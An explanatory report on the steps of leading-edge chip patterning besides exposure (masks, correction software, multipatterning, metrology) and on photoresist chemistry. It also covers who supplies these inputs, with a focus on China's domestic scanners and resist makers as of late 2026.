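# What leading-edge chip patterning needs besides the exposure tool, and who controls it

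## What must happen besides exposure before a printed pattern becomes a working chip?

Chipmakers use photolithography to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. An exposure tool, or scanner, shines light through a photomask (also called a mask or reticle), a plate that carries the pattern of one layer of the chip. The scanner's optics shrink the image and focus it on a wafer coated with photoresist, a light-sensitive film. ASML's *Lithography principles* describes the machine as essentially a projector that prints one patch, moves the wafer slightly and prints the next copy. A processor needs dozens of such layers, one on top of another.

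The Dutch company ASML dominates the market for scanners and is the only producer of machines that use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, or nm). These machines print the densest layers of the most advanced chips. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), at 248 nm from krypton fluoride (KrF) lasers or 193 nm from argon fluoride (ArF) lasers. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. According to Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*, US pressure blocked what would have been the first delivery, in 2019, to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker.

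A scanner leaves only a chemical change in a thin film. Turning that change into a wire or a transistor takes software, masks, chemicals, measuring tools, etching machines, and a factory that can run hundreds of steps in a row without ruining the wafer.

### One layer, step by step

A layer of fine metal wires in a processor, for example, starts as design data, a file of polygons that engineers lay out with chip-design software. They must follow the factory's rules on how narrow and how close together the shapes may be.

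A mask that copied those polygons exactly would print the wrong shapes. Light diffracts at the mask's edges, which rounds corners and shortens line ends, and chemical effects in the resist blur the image further. Engineers therefore use computational lithography, software that predicts how a mask will print and distorts the mask pattern in advance to cancel the errors. This became essential with the 130 nm generation of chips, according to ASML's *Computational lithography*. The software needs a model of the particular factory's process, which engineers calibrate with data from the scanners and from test wafers, so a copy of the program would be of limited use without that data.

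A mask shop then writes the corrected pattern onto a coated plate, usually with an electron beam, and etches, measures and repairs it. The pattern is normally four times as large on the mask as on the wafer. A scanner such as ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D* exposes fields of up to 26 by 33 mm, so the pattern on the mask can measure up to 104 by 132 mm. A mask flaw that prints will appear in every field the scanner exposes with that mask, on every wafer, so mask shops must start with nearly flawless plates and have tools to inspect and repair masks as well as write them.

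In the chip factory (the fab), a machine called a track spins a thin, even film of resist onto the wafer and bakes it. The resist has to suit the scanner's wavelength. The scanner finds alignment marks from earlier layers, lines up the mask with them and exposes the wafer field by field. Speed matters almost as much as sharpness. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi*, a 193 nm machine, handles 330 wafers an hour. The wafer then returns to the track for another bake, and a developer liquid dissolves either the exposed or the unexposed resist, depending on its type, leaving a stencil.

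Before etching, the fab measures the width of the lines in the resist stencil and the overlay, which is the error in position between this layer and the one beneath. ASML's *Measuring accuracy* describes two ways to do this. Optical tools analyse how light reflects from the wafer, and electron-beam tools analyse how electrons scatter from it. The fab can fix a mistake at this stage by washing off the resist and printing again, but etching makes the mistake permanent.

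Etching cuts the pattern into the material below the resist, using reactive plasma to remove whatever the resist leaves exposed. For a wire layer, this produces trenches in an insulating film. Other machines strip the leftover resist, clean the wafer, fill the trenches with metal and polish the surface flat. Inspection tools check for particles, broken wires and bridges between neighbouring wires, and engineers use the results to adjust the scanner settings and the correction model. The process then repeats for the next layer. A single defect in any layer can ruin a chip, so the share of working chips (the yield) depends on every step.

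### How fine a single exposure can print

The smallest pattern that a scanner can print follows from the Rayleigh criterion, which ASML writes as critical dimension = k1 × λ / NA. For a row of equal lines and spaces this becomes:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The pitch is the distance from one line to the next, so the half-pitch is the width of one line. Numerical aperture (NA) measures how much light the optics can collect. The factor k1 covers everything else: the illumination, the mask, the resist and process control. Its physical limit is 0.25.

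That limit comes from diffraction. A mask with regular lines splits the light into separate beams, called diffraction orders, which spread further apart as the pitch gets finer. The SPIE field guide *Optical Lithography* relates the smallest printable pitch to how many of these orders fit through the lens. An image of the lines needs at least two. If the light strikes the mask head-on, the central beam passes through the middle of the lens and its neighbours must fit on either side, which gives a k1 of 0.5. If the light comes in at an angle, the central beam can pass through one edge of the lens and a single neighbour through the opposite edge, which doubles the usable spread and lowers k1 to 0.25. At any finer pitch, only one beam gets through and no image of the lines forms.

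The highest numerical aperture (NA) available for 193 nm light is 1.35. ASML reaches it with immersion lithography, which puts a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. Without the water, an NA above 1 was impossible, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*. The two generations of EUV machine have NAs of 0.33 and 0.55.

| Machine type | Calculation at k1 = 0.25 | Theoretical half-pitch | ASML's rated resolution |
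|---|---|---|---|
| 193 nm immersion | 0.25 × 193 / 1.35 | 35.7 nm | 38 nm |
| EUV, NA 0.33 | 0.25 × 13.5 / 0.33 | 10.2 nm | about 13 nm |
| EUV, NA 0.55 ("High NA") | 0.25 × 13.5 / 0.55 | 6.1 nm | 8 nm |

Immersion machines already operate very close to the physical limit on resolution for a single exposure. Their 38 nm resolution corresponds to a k1 of 0.27, compared with a little over 0.3 for both EUV ratings. Better lenses or masks will not improve the resolution of a single 193 nm exposure much further.

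### Multipatterning

Suppose the wires in our layer have a pitch of 40 nm, so that each line is 20 nm wide. One EUV exposure at NA 0.33 can print this with a comfortable k1 of 0.49. One immersion exposure would need a k1 of 0.14, which is impossible. Immersion tools therefore need multipatterning, which builds one dense layer from several exposures, or from added deposition and etch steps.

In the version with several exposures, engineers split the layer's lines between two masks, so that each mask holds every other line. Each mask has a pitch of 80 nm, which an immersion scanner can print. The fab prints and etches one set of lines, coats the wafer again, and prints and etches the other set in the gaps. Press accounts of multiple patterning usually mean this technique. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* describes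 multiple patterning as repeated exposures of the same layer.

The other version, self-aligned patterning, makes extra lines by deposition and etching. The fab prints lines at a pitch of 80 nm, covers them with an even film, and etches the film off the flat surfaces, leaving it only on the lines' sidewalls. It then removes the original lines, which leaves two thin walls for each printed line, at half the pitch. These walls act as the stencil. Doing this twice gives four lines for each printed line. The fab usually needs further exposures to cut the lines wherever the circuit needs a gap.

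Both versions are expensive, and they fail in different ways. With two masks, any overlay error between the exposures changes the spacing by the same amount. If the second set of lines lands 2.5 nm off, which is the overlay figure ASML quotes between matched NXT:1980Fi machines, one 20 nm gap becomes 22.5 nm and its neighbour 17.5 nm. For ASML's more advanced *TWINSCAN NXT:2100i*, the figure is 1.3 nm. In self-aligned patterning, the spacing depends on the film's thickness instead, so deposition and etching have to control it, although the cuts still have to land in the right place. Engineers combine these errors with errors in size and roughness into a measure called edge placement error.

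Multipatterning has no sharp limit. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS, 2015), an industry planning document, assigned contact holes with pitches from 100 to 72 nm to double patterning and finer ones to triple or quadruple patterning. It also listed eightfold patterning with 193 nm light as a candidate for half-pitches between 11 and 7 nm. Each doubling adds steps, which raises the cost and creates more chances for error.

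### Four routes without ASML's EUV machines

DUV multipatterning is the only one of the alternatives that makes advanced logic chips in China today. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that SMIC made its "7 nm"-class chips (the name is a label; no feature on them measures 7 nm) with DUV machines it had stockpiled from ASML before restrictions took effect. A chipmaker using this method can maintain its installed scanners or replace them with domestic ones. The other steps in the patterning loop stay familiar, but the chipmaker has to do more of them.

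A domestic EUV machine would remove much of the multipatterning but introduce other problems. Most materials absorb EUV light, so the machine needs mirrors in a vacuum instead of the lenses in a DUV scanner. Each of ASML's mirrors has more than 100 layers of material and a surface smooth to less than the thickness of an atom. The mask has to be a mirror as well. Even ASML took a long time to get from a machine to a production process. According to Nikkei Asia, it had its first sample machines in 2006, but TSMC and Samsung did not use EUV machines for the most advanced chips until 2019.

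In nanoimprint lithography, a press pushes a patterned mould, called the template, into liquid resist. Ultraviolet light hardens the resist, and the press lifts the template off. Because no image is projected, the Rayleigh limit does not apply. But the template carries the pattern at its final size, so a 20 nm wire is 20 nm wide on the template, compared with 80 nm on an ordinary mask. The template also touches the wafer at every print.

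Electron-beam writing needs no mask, because a focused beam draws the circuit directly in the resist. In 2025 the city government of Hangzhou announced a commercial electron-beam machine, Xizhi, and claimed a line width of 8 nm and a precision of 0.6 nm. The technique is limited to mask making, research and prototypes. CSIS attributes this to speed rather than resolution, because the beam has to cross the wafer point by point, while a scanner exposes a whole pattern at once.

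The last two ideas are not new. ITRS's *Lithography* (2013) already had separate requirement tables for imprint templates and for maskless writing. The table below compares what each route requires of the other inputs.

| Input | DUV multipatterning | Domestic EUV | Nanoimprint | Electron-beam writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure tool | Needs immersion scanners, and more scanner time per wafer | Harder: new light source, mirrors and vacuum system | Drops projection optics; needs a precise press | Drops projection optics; needs far faster writing |
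| Resist | Needs ArF immersion resist, several coats per layer | Harder: needs a resist made for EUV | Needs a liquid resist that fills the template and releases cleanly | Needs an electron-sensitive resist |
| Mask or template | Harder: more masks per layer | Harder: fewer masks, but reflective ones | Harder: full-size features, wear from contact | Drops it |
| Mask writer and mask inspection | Needs both, for more plates | Harder: smaller flaws matter | Harder: no fourfold enlargement | Drops both for the layers it writes |
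| Correction software | Harder: must also split each layer between masks | Needs new models for EUV effects | Drops most optical correction; needs correction for distortion | Needs correction for electron scatter |
| Deposition and etching | Harder: many added steps | Needs them, with fewer repeats | Needs them | Needs them |
| Overlay control | Harder: errors add up within one layer | Needs it, at finer dimensions | Harder: contact can distort the pattern | Needs it |
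| Wafer inspection | Harder: more steps to check | Harder: smaller and more random defects | Harder: contact adds defects | Needs it |
| Process integration | Harder: a longer flow | Harder: a new flow to learn | Harder: little experience with logic chips | Harder: no volume process to copy |

Every patterning method still needs resist, etching, overlay control and inspection. Only electron-beam writing works without a mask, and it is also the furthest from a useful speed.

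### Where China's own machines stood in late 2026

On 27 July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion scanners. Reuters then identified it as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, founded in 2023, which had absorbed teams from the state scanner maker SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up with ties to Huawei. The plan was to make about five machines in 2026 and about 20 in 2027, so "mass production" overstates the scale. ASML deploys about 130 immersion systems in a typical year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.

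By 30 July the first five had gone out and the programme was entering validation in fabs, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). The intended customers include SMIC, the chipmaker Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. In validation, a fab tests whether a scanner can hold its resolution, overlay, speed and uptime all at once. Aishengna has published no figures for overlay or throughput, so the best available clue is a Financial Times comparison of the Yuliangsheng prototype with ASML's NXT:1950i. That platform started out with an overlay error of 3 nm and a throughput of 175 wafers an hour, according to Raaijmakers (2021). Tom's Hardware compares the Chinese machine with a "flagship" overlay of 2.5 nm, but that figure is for the NXT:1980Fi, which ASML sells for less critical layers, and the gap with the NXT:2100i is wider.

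There were still no signs of production use that autumn. In September, Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* reported that a UBS analyst put Chinese lithography at roughly ASML's 2004 level. The domestic scanners that do run in volume are simpler. SMEE said in November that its dry machines, which use KrF or longer-wavelength "i-line" light, had contributed to more than 10 million wafers, according to *China’s SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE* in the state newspaper Global Times. These machines cannot replace immersion scanners on the layers where SMIC uses them.

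EUV is further off. In December 2025 Reuters described a prototype in a Shenzhen laboratory that generates EUV light, but it had produced no chips by the summer of 2026. The official target for chips is 2028, though Reuters' sources thought 2030 more realistic. According to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, the Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed in October 2026 that China is developing EUV machines but gave no date, and acknowledged that its industry still works with DUV.

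The same month, a start-up, Langdao Silex, exhibited an EUV light source, which is only one part of a scanner, in Shanghai without switching it on. Its stated output is more than 15 watts, and commercial use is three to five years away, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. ASML's production sources deliver about 600 watts, and the power of the source limits how many wafers a scanner can expose in an hour. The gap is probably larger than these figures suggest, because the company appears to have counted light that no mirror has yet collected. A 1,000-watt laser with a conversion efficiency slightly above 2% yields about 20 watts at the plasma. Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within a decade.

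China is better placed in other parts of the loop. Domestic suppliers won more than 40% of Chinese fabs' spending on etching and deposition tools in 2025, 25% in metrology and 18% in lithography (mostly for older chips and packaging), according to industry association figures cited by Tom's Hardware. Strength in etching and deposition helps somewhat with multipatterning, which moves work from the scanner to those steps. But the shares cover all kinds of chips, so they are weak evidence of how the tools perform on the most demanding layers.

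A fab that lost ASML altogether would have to replace more than its scanners. ASML also sells software that corrects masks, and its *Metrology & inspection systems* lists YieldStar tools, which measure patterns with light, and HMI tools, which find defects with electron beams. ASML designs these products to work together, so that measurements from the wafer can be used to adjust the next exposure. A Chinese scanner maker would have to rebuild those connections or get its customers to do so with other suppliers' tools. Patterning also requires photoresist, which ASML does not sell. Chinese suppliers hold less than 1% of the market for the type that immersion scanners use, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026).

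## Why is photoresist hard to copy, and who can make it?

Photoresist is hard to copy because a manufacturer must make a version that prints billions of features without a fault, then reproduce it exactly from batch to batch. The basic chemistry is in textbooks, and most resists for KrF, ArF and EUV scanners belong to one family, the chemically amplified resists.

### How a chemically amplified resist works

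The liquid has three active ingredients in a solvent. A polymer forms the film, a photoacid generator releases acid on exposure, and a quencher, which is a base, neutralises acid. Galleni, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling the Reaction Mechanisms in a Chemically Amplified EUV Photoresist*, studied a model resist from the Japanese company Fujifilm that was 75.6% polymer, 17.3% photoacid generator and 7.1% quencher by weight. A fab turns such a liquid into a stencil in five steps:

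1. The track spins the liquid onto the wafer and bakes off the solvent. The developer, a mild alkaline solution, can barely dissolve the film that remains, because bulky "protecting groups" on the polymer cover the acidic groups that would react with it.
2. The scanner exposes the wafer. In the exposed areas, some of the photoacid generator breaks up and releases a strong acid. The polymer has hardly changed yet, so the film holds an invisible pattern of acid.
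3. The track bakes the wafer again, and the heat lets the acid cut protecting groups off the polymer. Each cut gives the acid back, so one acid molecule can drift through the film and cut many groups. This is the amplification.
4. During the same bake, the quencher neutralises stray acid. Where there is little acid it removes nearly all of it, and where there is plenty it makes little difference. This turns the gradual fading of the light at the edge of a line into a fairly sharp boundary.
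5. The developer washes away the polymer that has lost its protecting groups. Some processes use an organic solvent instead, which removes the unexposed polymer and leaves the reverse pattern.

Amplification makes resist fast enough for a factory because each photon sets off many reactions. It also blurs the pattern because the acid spreads before it stops.

EUV light makes the second step messier. A photon of 193 nm light carries about 6 electronvolts (eV), enough to excite a photoacid generator molecule directly. An EUV photon carries 92 eV and knocks an electron out of whatever molecule absorbs it. That electron knocks others loose, and the slower electrons produced at the end of this cascade cause most of the chemical reactions. In Levinson's simulations (*Challenges and limits to patterning using extreme ultraviolet lithography*, 2024), electrons scattered across several nanometres of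 a chemically amplified resist. The acid therefore forms some distance from where the photon was absorbed.

Chemists do not fully understand these reactions. Galleni and colleagues found that EUV light also destroys the negatively charged half of the photoacid generator, the part that should become the acid. The damage was clear at a dose of 200 millijoules per square centimetre (mJ/cm²), far more than a fab would normally use, so it may matter less in production. *More is not always better* (2026) reports that a photoacid generator that absorbs more EUV light may not make a better resist, because the light can split the molecule in ways that limit performance. Results like these are one reason resist makers rely heavily on trial and error.

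### Counting photons

A common way to state the exposure dose is in energy per area, but the film responds to individual photons. A dose of 30 mJ/cm² works out as follows:

- Energy per square nanometre: 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules
- EUV, at 92 eV or 1.47 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per photon: about 20 photons per square nanometre
- 193 nm, at 6.4 eV or 1.03 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per photon: about 290 photons per square nanometre

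The ratio is about 14, the same figure that *Recent efforts of vapour-phase strategies for EUV resist* (Chu, Le and colleagues, 2026) gives for absorbed photons.

Photons arrive at random, so if a patch of film absorbs N photons on average, the actual number typically varies by about the square root of N. If the film absorbs a fifth of the light, a patch 2 nm by 2 nm absorbs 16 EUV photons on average, give or take 4, or 25%. With 193 nm light, it absorbs about 230, give or take 15, or less than 7%.

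The difference is far greater for large shortfalls. About one EUV patch in 45 absorbs half the expected number of photons or fewer, while at 193 nm the chance is less than one in a million billion.

If a patch of resist at the edge of a line absorbs too few photons, it stays solid when it should dissolve, and the edge bulges. Too many photons dissolve resist that should have stayed. Line-edge roughness measures how far the resulting edge strays from a straight line. If a run of neighbouring patches in the gap between two lines gets too little light, a thread of resist remains and joins the lines (a bridge). Too much light can cut a line in two (a break), and a contact hole that gets too little may not open.

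Real films are less ragged than this example suggests, because the drifting acid and electrons average out differences between patches. But an advanced chip has billions of features, so even a failure rate of one in a billion is a problem.

A feature a few nanometres across also contains only a small number of photoacid generator and quencher molecules (*A Comparison of the Spatial Statistics of Random and Defined-Sequence Photoresist Films*, 2024). Based on the composition and density of the Fujifilm resist above, a cube of it 5 nm on a side would hold about 23 molecules of photoacid generator and 15 of quencher. These molecules are spread unevenly through the film, which adds to the roughness even if the light is uniform.

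### Resolution, roughness and sensitivity

Resist makers want fine resolution, smooth edges and high sensitivity, which means the resist needs only a low dose of light. Improving one usually makes another worse. Letting the acid travel further smooths out the noise and reduces the light needed, but it blurs the image. Extra quencher sharpens the image but uses up acid, so the scanner has to supply more light. A higher dose reduces the noise but slows the scanner.

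A common figure of merit, the Z-factor, combines all three:

Z = half-pitch³ × line-edge roughness² × dose

A lower Z is better. If the chemistry stays the same, Z is roughly constant, so halving the roughness takes four times the dose. Going from a half-pitch of 20 nm to 13 nm takes about 3.6 times the dose at the same roughness, and almost nine times if the roughness has to shrink in proportion. This is a rule of thumb, but it shows why a resist that works well for one generation of chips can be useless for the next.

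According to Chu and colleagues, the first chemically amplified EUV resists had a roughness of about 2.5 nm. After years of work on quenchers and other additives, it is still above 1.7 nm, while the industry's roadmap target is 0.7 nm by 2035. Levinson expects doses to approach or exceed 100 mJ/cm² soon, just to limit photon noise. A fab using the weak EUV sources that Chinese developers have shown so far would have to expose each wafer for longer or accept more random defects.

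Photon noise is less of a problem for immersion resists. The main challenge is forming a clean edge from the faint, low-contrast image that a 193 nm scanner projects near its resolution limit.

### Which resists work with which machines

ArF immersion resist is the type that matters most for China's present route. It cannot use the same polymer as KrF resist, because the benzene rings in KrF polymers absorb too much 193 nm light. It also must not leak acid generator into the water moving over it. A Chinese immersion scanner uses the same wavelength as one from ASML, so it can use the same resist, although the fab would have to retune the dose and the bakes.

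The DUV route therefore needs a lot of resist but no new resist chemistry. The broker Founder Securities estimates, in a research note carried by 金融界 (*方正证券：光刻材料全链条国产提速 高端品进入规模化交付新阶段*, 2026), that a 40 nm process uses ArF immersion lithography for only a few layers and a 7 nm process uses it for more than 35.

A domestic EUV scanner would need a different resist from the ones used for DUV. Chemically amplified EUV resists belong to the same family as the DUV ones, and chipmakers like them partly because they can keep most of their existing coating and developing equipment. But the formula has to respond to electrons as well as light, and work in a thinner film. It is also hard to develop an EUV resist without an EUV scanner. 愛傳媒's *大陸不是南韓 日本突襲禁運高階光刻膠無法造成「珍珠港事件」* (2026), an opinion piece from Taiwan, notes that a Chinese company that made an EUV resist today would have no machine to test it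 on and no customer to buy it.

Metal-oxide resists, the main alternative for EUV, use small clusters of tin and oxygen in place of the polymer. Tin absorbs EUV light strongly and stands up well to etching, and electrons travel less far in these films. Residue after development remains a problem, according to Chu and colleagues. The clusters are also fairly large. Levinson cites a measured distance of 1.8 nm between the centres of neighbouring clusters, a large fraction of the 8 nm target half-pitch.

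Smaller building blocks would need more light. Levinson estimated the dose for a film 20 nm thick in which each block must absorb one photon. On his assumptions, cubes 1 nm on a side need about 47 mJ/cm², and cubes 0.5 nm on a side need about 370 mJ/cm². To avoid the higher dose, he suggests layered films with tall, narrow blocks.

The US equipment maker Lam Research deposits tin-based resist from vapour instead of spinning it on as a liquid. In 2019 it reported a half-pitch of 12 nm with this kind of film, at an exposure dose of 79 mJ/cm². A fab that adopts dry resist needs new machines to deposit it, and also to develop it if that step is dry too.

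Electron-beam resists are closely related to EUV resists because electrons drive most of the chemical reactions in both. Chu and colleagues report that organic resists' sensitivities to the two kinds of exposure are strongly correlated, so laboratories often screen EUV candidates with an electron beam. This helps a country without EUV scanners only up to a point, because an electron-beam test cannot measure how well a film absorbs EUV photons, which determines the photon noise.

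Imprint resist is very different from the other resists. It is a runny mixture of small molecules, and it needs no acid pattern or developer because a template gives it its shape. It must fill every cavity in the template, shrink very little as it hardens, and separate cleanly from the template.

| Resist | What exposure does | Main difficulty | What a fab can carry over from DUV |
|---|---|---|---|
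| ArF immersion | Releases acid directly | Sharp edges from a faint image | Everything, with retuning |
| EUV, chemically amplified | Frees electrons, which release acid | Photon noise and acid blur | The type of chemistry and most track equipment; needs a new formula |
| EUV, metal-oxide | Frees electrons, which link metal clusters together | Residue, cluster size | Some track equipment for the liquid versions; needs new chemistry |
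| Electron-beam | Electrons change the film directly or release acid | Sensitivity, because the beam writes slowly | Some of the chemistry, which also helps with EUV research |
| Imprint | Hardens a liquid | Filling and release | Etching know-how; needs a new liquid |

### From a formula to a product

Chinese companies study finished foreign resists to work out what is in them, according to a Sinolink Securities analyst quoted in *Trung Quốc chỉ tự sản xuất được 3% vật liệu quang khắc* on the Vietnamese news site Báo Mới. Chemical analysis can identify a sample's ingredients, but it reveals much less about how the maker purified them and kept every batch the same.

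Advanced resists must be extremely pure, and suppliers aim to keep metal contamination down to parts per billion, or even parts per trillion. One part per trillion of iron in a kilogram of resist is a billionth of a gram, which could still form about 30 million particles 20 nm across, each as wide as one of the wires in our example. Resist problems can affect even experienced buyers such as TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker. A 2019 problem on its 16 nm and 12 nm lines cost the company $550 million, according to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

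Keeping batches consistent is a separate problem, because a polymer is a mixture of chains with different lengths and slightly different compositions. If the mixture changes between batches, the film dissolves faster or slower and the lines come out at a different width. The fab has already tuned its dose, etching and mask corrections to the old batch.

The resist maker depends on suppliers for the small molecules that make up the polymer (monomers), the finished polymer (resin) and the photoacid generator. China still imports most of these raw materials, according to Founder Securities. Most statistics count a resist that a Chinese company mixes from Japanese resin as domestic, but the company could not keep making it for long if the resin supply were cut off.

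Some Chinese companies and labs are working on advanced photoresist and its ingredients. TrendForce's *China Pushes Advanced Photoresist as Xuzhou B&C Targets KrF and ArF* (2026) reports that Xuzhou B&C Chemical makes its own monomers, resins and photoacid generators, and in 2012 became the only supplier outside Japan to JSR, a leading Japanese resist maker. Dou's *Shanghai AI Lab, Partners Develop Key Chipmaking Material* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Shanghai AI Laboratory and its partners achieved stable production of a KrF resin using an AI-driven synthesis platform. But resin is only one ingredient of photoresist, and ArF resist uses a different resin.

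Resist also needs matching layers underneath. One absorbs light that would otherwise reflect off the wafer and blur the image. Another, often a carbon-rich film, carries the pattern into the material below when the resist is too thin to withstand etching. A resist that works on one underlayer may collapse or leave residue on another. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan estimates that the worldwide market for these and other supporting materials was 21.0 billion yuan in 2025, almost as large as the 22.8 billion yuan market for resist itself. The estimates appear in a draft listing document that the Chinese materials company Dinglong filed with the Hong Kong stock exchange.

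China has made more progress with underlayers than with advanced resist. According to TrendForce's *China Photoresist Maker Hengkun Goes Public on STAR Market with YMTC-Tied Fund* (2025), the Xiamen company Hengkun sold 232 million yuan of carbon underlayer material in 2024, more than 10% of the Chinese market, and displaced Japanese suppliers.

The track (or coater-developer) also affects the result. It must spread a film a few tens of nanometres thick across a 300 mm wafer, with thickness varying by well under a nanometre. It must also bake every wafer at the same temperature and after the same delay, because the acid keeps moving during that delay. Traces of ammonia in the air can neutralise acid at the film's surface, so the machine filters the air.

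In early 2023, Japanese companies supplied nearly all the tracks used on advanced lines. Tokyo Electron put its own share of the world market at roughly 90% in the early 2020s, and Screen, also Japanese, was a distant second. SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*, from early 2023, described the equipment as entirely Japanese, but the Chinese company Kingsemi was already selling tracks, mostly for less demanding work.

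The last obstacle is qualification by the customer. A fab must test a new resist with its own scanners, underlayers and etching recipes to check that the finished chips work as well as before. This usually takes two to three years, according to the Sinolink analyst. For the most advanced processes, qualification is so strict that switching suppliers becomes very expensive, according to 聯合新聞網's *日本官方傳賣 JSR 股權 業界關注恐牽動半導體光阻液市場版圖*. Established suppliers have already gone through this thousands of times. The Japanese makers have developed several thousand production formulas with fabs, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *日本，不敢断供光刻胶* (2026).

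All this effort goes into a product with worldwide sales of little more than $3 billion a year. That helps explain why so few chemical companies have tried to enter the market, and why Chinese ones need subsidies.

Fabs cannot solve this problem by stockpiling resist. High-end resists last only three to six months, according to TrendForce's *Japan Rumored to Curb Photoresist Exports as China Targets 40% Self-Sufficiency* (2025). A chipmaker can run stockpiled scanners for years, but it has to keep buying resist.

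### The leading suppliers

Five companies have about 85% of the world photoresist market, according to figures that TrendForce cited in March 2026. Four are Japanese (JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Fujifilm) and together have more than 70%, which leaves less than 15% for the fifth, DuPont of the United States. Seishin Trading estimated in December 2025 that Japan makes 50% to 80% of world output, according to Báo Mới. The width of that range suggests that all these figures are rough.

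Estimates for single companies are no firmer. *世界シェア25％！ 東京応化工業が半導体｢EUVフォトレジスト｣で独走する理由* (田宮, 2025) puts Tokyo Ohka Kogyo at 25% of the world market, and 聯合新聞網 put JSR at up to 30% in November 2026. Both fit the five-company total. The widely repeated claim that Shin-Etsu and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo alone control about 80% of the world market does not fit, because it would give Shin-Etsu 55% and leave too little for JSR.

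The market for EUV resist is even more concentrated. JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu had about 90% of it in 2025, according to QYResearch figures in the Korean publication Digital Today, which also mentions an estimate of more than 95%. FACTA's *シェアトップ／快進撃続く「東京応化工業」揺さぶるJSRの「MOR」* (2026) names Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and JSR as the two leaders and presents JSR's metal-oxide resist as a threat to Tokyo Ohka Kogyo.

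JSR entered metal-oxide resist by buying the American start-up Inpria in 2021, so an important US technology now belongs to a Japanese company. Mitsui Chemicals now plans to buy JSR for 1.84 trillion yen, according to 中财网's *三井并购JSR加速光刻胶供应链重构 国产替代逻辑升维* (2026). The sale would leave the number of big resist makers unchanged but give JSR the backing of a larger chemical group.

South Korea has been trying to reduce its dependence on Japan since 2019, when the Japanese government restricted exports of resist and other materials. Based on the figures above, Korean and all other suppliers together have at most 10% of the EUV resist market. Dongjin Semichem is still developing its EUV resists. Digital Today reports that fabs struggle to get good yields from the most advanced EUV processes without Japanese materials.

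虎嗅网 is more optimistic. It says Korea is one or two generations behind Japan in EUV resist but has a complete ArF supply chain, which could serve Chinese fabs if Japan stopped selling. The article was written to argue that Japan would not dare stop, and it does not address how long Chinese fabs would take to qualify the Korean products.

In China, Japanese makers have 76% of the market, according to 中财网's *光刻胶国产替代加速 ArF验证突破引爆供应链重构* (2026).

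### What Chinese companies sell

The oldest resists in common use are for g-line and i-line light (436 and 365 nm), which prints the coarser layers. Chinese makers sell these in volume.

They also sell smaller amounts of KrF resist. 愛傳媒 reports steady volume production at Beijing Kehua, Xuzhou B&C and Jingrui, with long-term contracts worth several hundred million yuan. Hengkun's KrF sales grew almost thirtyfold in two years but were still only 13.5 million yuan in 2024. Shanghai Sinyang has been working on resist since about 2016 and has sold some KrF resist for mature processes, according to 東洋経済オンライン's *フォトレジストに露光装置…中国の半導体サプライチェーン〈国産化総力戦〉で日本メーカーが迫られる踏み絵*. Sinyang received 11 million yuan in state subsidies for resist development in 2025.

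Most news about ArF resist is about samples, approvals and first orders. Nata Opto-electronic has the clearest record of sales. Its ArF revenue passed 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in 2024, and its supply remained stable in 2025, according to ECNS's *External challenges catalyzing semiconductor supply chain self-sufficiency* (2026). The company says it can make 50 tonnes a year, but capacity is a poor guide to how much fabs are buying.

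Hengkun has passed validation for an immersion photoresist and sells small amounts. Dinglong's first orders for ArF and KrF resist came to just over 1 million yuan, according to Tom's Hardware's *China developing critical chipmaking supply chains*. It has built production lines anyway, completing the first phase in 2024 and starting up the second in 2026, according to its listing document on HKEXnews. Xuzhou B&C says that leading chipmakers have verified its more advanced KrF and ArF products and that sales are starting to grow, but its goal is to mass-produce several of the core materials for advanced chips within five years.

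Chinese EUV resist is still in the laboratory, and as of December 2026 no Chinese company supplied it commercially. Tsinghua University announced a new EUV resist in July 2025, according to DIGITIMES's *News tagged photoresist*. Later that year, a team led by Peking University reported a better way to observe resist molecules, which could help makers reduce defects, according to Cao in *Tech war*.

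### Why the self-sufficiency figures disagree

Published estimates of the share of its photoresist that China makes itself differ by a factor of three or more. The China Electronic Materials Industry Association's estimates are the most useful because they separate the types of resist. The table compares them with Frost & Sullivan's estimates of the Chinese market in 2025 and with higher claims of self-sufficiency.

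| Type | Chinese market, 2025 | Association's estimate of Chinese share | Sales this implies | Higher claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g-line and i-line | 1.1 billion yuan | 20–25% | 220–275 million yuan | Over 30% (虎嗅网); over 60% (愛傳媒) |
| KrF | 2.4 billion yuan | About 3% | About 70 million yuan | Over 15% (虎嗅网) |
| ArF | 3.5 billion yuan | Under 1% | Under 35 million yuan | None |

Part of the disagreement comes from wafer size. 愛傳媒 puts the Chinese share of g-line and i-line resist at more than 60% across all wafers, including the small ones that makers of simple chips use, but at 20–25% for the better processes on 12-inch wafers. The second figure matches the association's. However, an undated article from the market information service SMM gives a share of about 20% for 6-inch wafers. Writers seem to have copied the percentages without keeping track of what they referred to.

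Chinese makers' share of the whole market depends on whether it is measured by sales value or weight. If the association's percentages refer to sales value, the share was about 5% in 2025. 虎嗅网 gives 15% for 2024, but its own figures for g-line, i-line and KrF resist, with 1% for ArF, come to only about 10% by value. The share would be higher by weight, because the cheaper resists would make up more of the total.

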